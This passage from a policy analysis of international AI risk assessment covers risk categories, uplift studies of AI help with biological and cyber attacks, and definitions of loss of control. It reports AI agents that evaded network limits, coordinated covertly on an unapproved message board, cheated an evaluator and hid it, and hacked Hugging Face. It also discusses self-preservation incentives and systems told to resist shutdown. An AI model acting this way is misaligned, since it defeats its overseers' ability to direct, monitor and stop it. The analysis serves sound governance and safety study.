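| China's Framework 2.0 | Application risk, perhaps also derivative | Inherent risk, perhaps also application | Inherent risk, with a higher grade for wide use |
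| EU law | Systemic risk, if large-scale harm could follow | Systemic risk only if large-scale harm could follow | Possibly systemic risk, because of the scale |
| UN Panel | Security | Security | Health, and governance and reliability |

### What gets counted twice, and what gets missed

Suppose wrong advice from an AI system seriously injures 1,000 people. The experts writing the sections on reliability and automation bias could both cite those injuries, and a reader who added up the two sections would get 2,000. Few assessments currently add up injuries like this, but a committee that ranks the categories by importance could double-count the same harm without noticing.

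Manipulation also falls into more than one category. The Safety Report lists it under malicious use, but the same section covers companion chatbots that foster dependence even when no one uses them maliciously, because their developers optimised them to keep people talking.

Omissions are harder to spot. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to 1% of a million patients. The 10,000 errors could be scattered, or they could be the same error given to every patient with one disease. The error rate is the same, but in the second case nobody with the disease gets good advice, and asking a friend to check with the same chatbot doesn't help. A reliability test that measures only the error rate would miss this, and a study of how much people trust AI would not test for it.

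Gradual loss of control also falls between categories. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer manage without it, even if nobody intends this and no system fails. Bengio and colleagues exclude this possibility from their section on loss of control, which covers AI systems that actively undermine control. They discuss similar scenarios under autonomy, but only partly.

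Better categories would solve some of these problems. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, which the MIT AI Risk Repository summarises, uses four: misuse, accident, loss of control and systemic risk. The instructed escape could then be classed as loss of control rather than as a malfunction. But a harm can have several causes under any set of categories.

The Safety Report's categories are still useful because they suggest who could address a harm. Police can pursue a fraudster, engineers can fix an unreliable model, and a labour ministry can help workers who lose their jobs. A government needs both police and engineers to deal with the hijacked agent, so putting that case in only one category would leave out half of the response. It makes sense to keep the three categories as chapters, label each harm with all its causes, as Slattery and colleagues do, and count it once in any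 total.

### Whether the list should be narrow or broad

Better labels would not settle which risks belong in an international assessment, and no existing list of risks is complete. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and that the broadest covered 19.

A narrow list of risks lets a report cover each one in more depth. The 2026 Safety Report devotes about eight pages to loss of control, including which capabilities an AI system would need and what laboratory tests have shown. The UN Panel had seven domains to cover in a shorter report and gave the subject only a few short passages.

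A narrow list of risks is also easier to agree on, at least among the countries that build the most advanced AI or regulate its developers. Chinese standards officials and developers preparing for EU rules are both concerned about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But these shared concerns do not amount to agreement on which risks matter most. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue.

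A broad list of risks can produce direct contradictions, for example over political content. The Chinese authorities consider AI that spreads forbidden political content a risk. The UN Panel worries about state control of information, and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. The members of a committee could all agree to list "information risks", but only because they would mean opposite things by the term.

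The two sides disagree less about labour than about subjects such as bias, language exclusion and concentration of power. The Safety Report kept labour when it made cuts, China's drafters expanded their treatment of it, and the UN Panel gives the economy its own domain.

For countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere, these can be the more pressing problems. Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword to the Safety Report that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He also called fair access to data and computing power essential. The UN Panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. Most of the 118 countries that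 take no part in the major discussions on AI governance are in the Global South, so a list of risks drawn up by the participating countries will reflect those countries' own concerns.

The neglected subjects affect the size of the risks on the narrow list, which is a better argument for a broad list than fairness. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Experts who tested a model's safeguards against fraud only in English could therefore underestimate the risk of malicious use in much of the world. The safeguards may also miss local kinds of crime, such as scams in East Africa that use mobile money and local languages. Concentration of power also affects these risks, because a few private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and about which models are too dangerous to release.

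An assessment can cover a narrow list of risks, but its experts should ask how language, bias and market power change each one. A separate body can cover the other subjects, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues had in mind when they narrowed the Safety Report to complement the UN Panel.

That arrangement is weak because each body can assume the other is covering a subject. The UN Panel never promised to cover everything the Safety Report dropped, and states that it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. It covers bias, privacy and the environment, but its preliminary report mentions copyright only in passing. An author who wants to know whether training AI on copyrighted books does harm will therefore find little in either body's 2026 report. The two bodies could avoid such gaps by publishing a joint list of the subjects each will cover and those neither will.

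## What counts as malicious use, and how AI's contribution is measured

Malicious use is the easiest category of AI risk to agree on. Chinese standards officials, European regulators and the UN Panel disagree about much else, but they all worry about people using AI to commit crimes or build weapons.

In cases of malicious use, someone is usually responsible, and what they did was usually illegal before AI. Fraud and blackmail were crimes long before voice cloning, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons regardless of the tools used to make them. So a government can prosecute a fraudster without first deciding whether AI systems have goals.

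Some of the harm has already happened. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who transferred millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Nobody has good figures for how common AI-enabled fraud is, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it.

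Agreement is harder to reach on where the category ends.

### Whose intent counts

In the Safety Report, malicious use means that the user deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) also consider the views of the technology's creators. They define misuse as intentionally using a technology in a way that its creators "did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful".

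A criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot falls under both definitions. The definitions differ when the maker shares the criminal's aims. Underground markets sell AI tools built for hacking, and someone who buys one and attacks a hospital is using it as its maker intended, so this is not misuse under the second definition. A dissident who gets a chatbot to write a leaflet that its maker forbids might count as a misuser under that definition, even without meaning any harm.

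An international body is better off with the Safety Report's definition, because the other one lets companies and the governments that regulate them decide what counts as misuse. But the Safety Report's definition relies on the user's intent, and a schoolboy who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate may intend it only as a joke. Criminal law often holds people responsible for harm they knowingly risked, and an assessment body could adopt that rule.

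### Whether states are included

Boulanin and colleagues count misuse by states as well as by private groups. So does the Safety Report, which describes government-linked groups using AI to analyse software flaws and write code for hacking tools.

The UN Panel has less freedom because General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits it to "the non-military domain", so it leaves out military chemical and biological misuse. Its list of gaps in the evidence accordingly mentions only "non-State actors", although states ran the largest biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century.

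Governments would probably not have agreed to a panel that examined their military secrets. Such a panel might not have learned much anyway, because data on how states use AI in this field is often classified, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Other forums do not fill the gap. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond their scope, while diplomats working on autonomous weapons concentrated on AI developed for the military. A state weapons programme that uses a civilian chatbot is therefore outside the main focus of both. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, since it is unclear whether an intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign power grid is acting in the military domain.

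### How much harm is enough

Researchers who test AI for dangerous abilities cannot test for every crime, so they set a minimum level of harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers only chemical, biological and radiological attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

This kind of minimum suits a test of one model but would be a poor rule for an international assessment. Each fake intimate image mainly harms one person, but if 2.2% of the people in a country of 50 million had been victims, that would be 1.1 million people. An assessment body should at least say whether its minimum applies to a single incident or to a year's total, because the two would produce different lists of risks.

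### Uplift and the comparison group

A criminal who used AI might have succeeded without it. To find out how much AI contributed, researchers estimate uplift:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the best other means

If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with AI and 6 in 100 complete it without, the uplift is 4 percentage points. Researchers often report a ratio instead, which can mislead when the chance of success without AI is tiny. Going from one in a million to four in a million is a fourfold increase, and so is going from 20% to 80%.

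The answer also depends on what the comparison group may use. In this invented example, 10% of novices succeed with a new model:

| Comparison group may use | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, but no internet | 1% | 9 points |
| The internet | 6% | 4 points |
| The internet and last year's AI models | 9% | 1 point |

All three figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one has to name its baseline, as with any marginal risk. A baseline of existing AI models should include downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove.

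Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. Most uplift studies cannot settle this because they recruit novices.

### What the trials found

In early 2025, AI models began to outperform biology experts on written tests. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, this left open whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not do without it.

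*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps novices with biology tasks. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

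Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. By the formula above, the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates also reduced the trial's statistical power. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

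There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The result was very different for work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the gap between their results is not due to newer models.

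One explanation is that laboratory work needs practical skill that text cannot teach. Hong and colleagues' participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Wrong advice was therefore also an obstacle, and AI companies can fix it more easily than a lack of practical skill.

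In a later and larger study, published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans on paper, with an unreleased AI model or with only the internet. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. They report that changes to the model's training and filters then brought it back below their thresholds.

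"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. The chemical plans improved in some practical respects when people revised them with AI, but not by enough to count as material. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only the specialists' guesses about what would have worked.

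In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) doubt that uplift studies should give a yes-or-no answer. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That description would probably be more useful to an assessment body, which, unlike a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, does not need a yes or a no.

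### What a null result from 2025 means now

The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence about novices using the models of summer 2025. It makes a very large effect unlikely, since the plausible range for a typical task stops at about 2.6 times. It also shows that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

The results from Hong and colleagues do not show that the models tested gave no help, and they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave accurate advice more often. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI, and AI agents can now operate specialised biology software for people who could not use it themselves. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their results as a worst case.

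A repeat of the trial might still find little uplift, because people without practical skill can fail even with good advice. But until someone runs it, nobody should cite the 2025 result as evidence that current models are safe.

Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, newer models would very likely help at least as much, unless their developers had added better safeguards. But a null result for the 2025 models doesn't show that newer models won't help, so an assessment that cites one should state which models the researchers tested and when.

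### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave out how many people attempt an attack. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, 0.2 attacks a year would succeed. A model that adds one percentage point of uplift raises each group's chance to 2% and doubles the average to 0.4. If the model also makes an attack look feasible enough that 40 groups try, the average rises to 0.8. A trial cannot detect this increase in attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants and give them the task.

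The law limits the evidence further. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of AI and weapons might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks. The UN Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the biological danger.

There is much more direct evidence of AI use in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. But they could not tell whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Recorded attacks have risen, but better detection could explain some of the rise, and there is no comparison group of hackers without AI.

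### The same skill in attack and defence

Technology is "dual-use" when it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. For example, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers use them to break in or help defenders repair them.

The UN Panel reports that in 2026, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

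Defenders also gained from the same ability. The Firefox browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, each closing a hole that an attacker might have used.

Whether a more capable model raises or lowers the risk depends largely on whether attackers or defenders act first. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to get and install the repair for a software flaw, and an attacker needs 60 days to find the flaw, so the attacker is too late. If a better model cuts the attacker's time to 10 days, the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If the same model also helps the software's maker and the hospital finish the repair in 5 days, the attacker is again too late.

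Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable cybersecurity models to selected organisations. This helps everyone who uses the software those organisations repair. It helps less if a hospital runs obscure local software or has nobody to install the updates. The Panel also warns that poorer countries have less capacity to protect themselves.

Biology is dual-use too, since knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen can also help researchers develop a vaccine. But defenders respond more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can release a fix overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before the public can get it. The same improvement in an AI model's abilities could therefore be tolerable in cybersecurity and dangerous in biology.

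## What counts as loss of control, and the case for including it

Loss of control has few documented cases and no obvious culprit, whereas governments can usually describe who they fear will misuse AI, such as fraudsters or terrorists. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the probability of loss of control as particularly contested. This is partly because experts define it differently, so two people who disagree about how likely it is may be estimating the chances of different events.

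### From Bletchley to the UN Panel

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about losing control of AI decades ago. Governments jointly raised them in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Almost anyone could agree to that wording, but it gives no way to tell whether such an issue has occurred.

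Six months later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. It assessed the risk from the AI systems of the time as negligible. Experts disagreed about future systems and had no agreed method for resolving the disagreement. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

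The first full edition of the Safety Report, in January 2025, referred to AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues still used that phrase in places in February 2026, but their section on loss of control is stricter, covering cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The European Union and the United Nations chose looser definitions, which leave out how hard it would be to regain control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), as quoted in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applied the term to cases where humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an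 autonomous system.

The table compares the definitions on four points. Some of the entries are inferences, because most of the documents do not address every point.

| Definition | Minimum severity | Must control be hard to regain? | Does ceding control gradually count? | Does a brief, local failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear |
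| Interim Report, May 2024 | None | Implied | Partly | No |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Focus on particularly severe cases | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | None in the definition itself | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| UN Panel, September 2026 | None | No | Possibly | Possibly |

### Where the definitions part ways

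Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. The interim report pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. People can therefore lose control of something permanently and suffer only modest harm. Harm can also be severe when control is easily regained. For example, an AI system that ran a power grid for one hour against its operators' wishes could kill people in hospitals and on the roads, even if the operators could then switch it off easily.

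Experts also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over more and more decisions, because of competition or because they trust the system, until nobody can usefully check those decisions. Suppose a finance ministry lets AI draft its annual budget for ten years, and by the end no official knows how to write one, though the AI has never resisted anybody. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and the 2025 Safety Report would count this as loss of control if there were no clear way back, but the report's 2026 edition would not.

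Whether a brief failure counts as loss of control depends partly on how the word "or" is read. In ordinary English, people who "cannot direct, constrain or stop" a system can do none of the three. A regulator could also read the phrase as meaning that they have lost at least one of these abilities, which would cover many more cases. The EU's wording has the same ambiguity. Translators may have to choose between the two meanings when they put the UN definition into the UN's five other official languages. The word "reliably" adds to the difficulty, because people who can stop a system nine times out of ten cannot reliably stop it.

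Definitions also differ on whose control matters. If a thief steals a model and runs it on his own computers, the developer has lost control of it but the thief controls it. The Safety Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" excludes this case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* refers to a human operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count a system as out of control when its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it.

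Some definitions are broad enough to include everyday faults. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which loss of control includes any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes two sentences when a user asked for one would qualify. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains that the Chinese phrase for "loss of control" can describe anything that no longer follows established rules or human intentions. A Chinese negotiator could therefore call a local failure "loss of control" without meaning that humanity was in danger.

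Other industries also use "loss of control" broadly. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the car industry a vehicle turning away from its driver's intended path. By that standard, a driver who skids on ice and recovers has lost control. This broad usage is useful for learning from near misses, but a government that heard the phrase used for both a skid and human extinction would soon stop paying attention to it.

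### A scale instead of a line

Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control. They plotted 12 scenarios from the research literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), then divided the scenarios into three groups.

A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great sacrifice. The line between the two is an economic threshold borrowed from the US government, which uses it to identify national-level events. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

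The scale would let someone report a minor failure without calling it a catastrophe or ignoring it. It would also help with the disagreement between the Safety Report and the EU, because the EU's definition could include deviations, while the Safety Report's 2026 edition covers only strict loss of control and the more persistent bounded cases.

The scale has a gap, though. A program that copied itself around the internet for decades while doing little damage would be persistent but not severe, so it would be too hard to contain to count as a deviation and too harmless for the other two groups. The interim report's comparison with computer viruses suggests such cases are quite plausible. Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so the finance ministry example has no place on the scale either. An assessment body could fill the gap by rating severity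 and persistence separately and using the three names only as shorthand.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

For active loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions, all of which would have to hold.

The first is that an AI system is capable enough. It would need some combination of the abilities to plan over long periods, deceive people, evade monitoring, recognise when someone is testing it, and copy itself to other computers. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough.

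The system must also have a propensity to use these abilities against human control. The usual concern is misalignment, which can arise when developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal when developers reward the right thing. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

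There is a theoretical reason to expect misaligned systems to resist control. Most goals are harder to achieve if somebody may interfere, so a system pursuing almost any goal has some incentive to avoid interference. The 2025 Safety Report quotes one researcher's version: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Mathematical models support the idea, but some of the main ones assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal, which is false because developers have considerable influence over what their systems learn to pursue.

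Finally, the system's environment must give it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues look at how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot with no access to other computers cannot copy itself onto them, whatever its goals.

Small disagreements about each condition can multiply into a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that AI systems will have the necessary capabilities by some date, a 50% chance that such systems would use them against people, and a 50% chance that they would then have the opportunity. The overall probability is 20%. Another expert gives 40%, 10% and 25%, for an overall probability of 1%. Their estimates differ by factors of two, five and two on the separate conditions, and by a factor of 20 overall. Asking them about each condition would at least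 show that most of their disagreement is about the systems' propensity to use their capabilities against people.

In practice the conditions affect one another. A more capable system can gain access to resources that nobody meant to give it, so an expert who thinks the capabilities are likely should usually raise their estimate for opportunity too.

### When a person causes it on purpose

The Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, although a person could cause it deliberately. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure in machine learning who wrote that "we should not resist succession" by AI. It also describes how a single person with a capable enough system might cause loss of control by instructing the system to resist interference and ignore any later requests.

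The instruction to ignore all later requests is a good reason not to treat this case as ordinary malicious use. A criminal who uses AI to write malware still controls the AI, but someone who gives this instruction has given up their own control, and arresting them would not restore it. The response then depends on the system, as it would if the loss of control were accidental. But police and intelligence services could still prevent the act beforehand, and the 2025 edition found little research on safeguards against it. Bengio and colleagues discuss the case briefly and say that nobody knows how common such motives are.

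### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. Then AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into real computer systems.

According to the summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the events took place between May and July. The agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

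OpenAI let three outside investigators examine part of this during a total of six days at the company. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

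The investigation was independent, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the team to look only at that one week in July. For the rest of the period, the public record depends largely on what the companies have disclosed.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition:

- Under the interim report's definition it was not, because people were able to stop the agents once they understood the harm.
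- It does not meet the Safety Report's standard in either full edition. Control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly to regain.
- The EU's definition fits if losing one ability is enough, since OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably. It does not fit if people must also have been unable to shut them down.
- The UN Panel's definition gives the same split result, for the same reason.
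- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, require that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and that this leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The oversight failed and the consequences were unintended, but calling them potentially catastrophic would be a stretch.
- The senators' bill and the Chinese usage clearly cover it.
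- On the scale by Stix and colleagues it was probably a deviation, since the harm did not approach a national emergency.

The UN Panel is careful to present the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control. It headed its press release with the claim that "key risk factors" came together. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said in the release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all appeared in a real system and "not a laboratory". The computers the agents broke into were indeed outside a laboratory, but the agents were in training and tests for cybersecurity, where breaking into systems is part of the exercise. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about hacking agents under pressure to score well than about an AI system that books flights.

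The incident involved many agents working together, which earlier analysis covered poorly. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies a safety engineering method, focuses on a simple arrangement with one controller and lists systems of several AI agents among the cases it does not fully address.

### Was the February judgement wrong?

In February 2026, the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues stated that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". About five months later, AI agents ran a coordinated attack over several days. This does not necessarily mean that the report was wrong.

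Its conclusion holds up better than its reasoning. Under its own definition, control is lost only if people cannot regain it without enormous cost, and in July they could. No published account shows that the agents could have kept running despite a determined effort to shut them down. The evidence that models could do so was also thin in February, when they could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

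Two of the supporting observations now look outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also wrote that models that tried to undermine oversight in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The agents in July worked together for days, adapted to obstacles and caused real damage before anyone stopped them.

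By July, the edition's evidence was at least seven months old. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the relevant capabilities were improving and that nobody could say when they would become dangerous, but a reader who remembered only "current systems lack the capabilities" would still have been badly prepared. An assessment body that makes this sort of judgement should date it and name the models it applies to, as with null results on biological weapons.

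### Too speculative to include?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against giving the risk much weight in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity or the internet, and that people can control it with familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They think a system that pursued its instructions in absurdly harmful ways would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

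The incident partly supports them. The failure appeared during training and testing, people noticed it, and the UN Panel itself says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". But their argument relies on companies using the familiar methods, and one of the world's leading AI developers did not use them well enough. Axios also reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

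Sceptics can evidently take part in an assessment that covers the risk. Kapoor was one of the writers of the 2026 edition of the Safety Report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, according to its disclaimer.

Including a risk in the assessment does not require accepting that it is large, only that it has a specific causal path and some evidence for the steps. Active loss of control now has both, since the three conditions describe a path and there is at least some evidence for each of them. It is still untested whether AI systems could hold out against people trying to shut them down, and how this would lead to catastrophe. The 2025 edition says researchers have sketched the path to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Human extinction may belong in an assessment as a possibility that some experts take seriously,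 but the evidence about hacked servers should not be counted as evidence for it.

Governments also need the science on loss of control because they have begun to legislate on it. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires leading developers to report loss-of-control incidents. The EU's Code requires developers to assess loss of control as a systemic risk. The House of Lords Library records that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". If the international bodies left the subject out, officials would depend more on the companies they regulate.

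### The problem of evidence that cannot count against it

A more awkward complaint is that nothing could disprove the risk. People take misbehaviour in a test as a sign of danger, but good behaviour may mean that the model recognised the test. When people stop an incident, the Panel points out that this does not show they could stop the next one. Each of these statements is reasonable, but together they can rule out any evidence against the risk.

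Researchers can assess loss of control by testing for the properties that could contribute to it. Uuk and colleagues looked at 19 studies of eight such properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control.

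Some of the evidence counted against the risk. The two available studies on autonomous replication gave conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", and the study with the best methods found evidence against it. However, Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments. A model that answers questions about itself correctly may only be repeating its training data, and the two assessments disagree partly because Uuk and colleagues were not satisfied that the studies had ruled this out.

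So the separate claims can be proved wrong, even if the general idea is hard to refute. The review's limits also don't consistently favour either side. It excludes passive loss of control and covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. On the other hand, its authors picked studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

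### A distraction from what companies did

The other main objection is that talk of AI escaping control excuses people from responsibility. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Hugging Face incident was a company's failure of secure design and oversight. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, harmful shortcuts were the logical result. On this view, the company's liability would be reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

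They also object to the Panel's vocabulary. The brief includes a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" do not imply a human-like mind, but it then compares the agents' reasoning with a pattern from human psychology and describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the Panel's earlier report. The critics are right about this, and the Safety Report shows that such language is avoidable. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, without assuming anything about what the system thinks or feels.

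Their main argument is less convincing. A system that reaches its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted is a standard example of misalignment, so their account of the incident describes the misalignment they say did not happen. It is also possible to blame the company and still study the agents. If a dog bites a child in the park, the owner may be negligent for letting it off the lead, but a court would still want to know whether the dog tended to bite, because that affects what the owner could have foreseen. Similarly, research on how often agents behave like this would make it harder for the next company to claim that it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

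The worry that loss of control takes attention from other risks is more justified. Experts have limited time, and the 2026 Safety Report gave loss of control a full section while dropping bias and privacy. Uuk and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, advise regulators not to divert limited resources from risks with stronger evidence. Some work on loss of control also helps with other risks. Tests of persuasion and replication are relevant to criminal misuse, and secure test environments would protect Hugging Face regardless of one's views on extinction. Passive loss of control deserves more of the attention that loss of control still receives, because it has been studied little and doesn't require assuming that AI systems will turn against anyone.

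### What would change people's minds

Sceptics could reasonably ask for a case outside cybersecurity in which agents doing ordinary work undermined oversight without a prompt or test pushing them towards it. A case in which agents kept operating after competent people had tried to shut them down would be even stronger evidence. Such persistence was missing in July, and it would be difficult to explain as carelessness alone.

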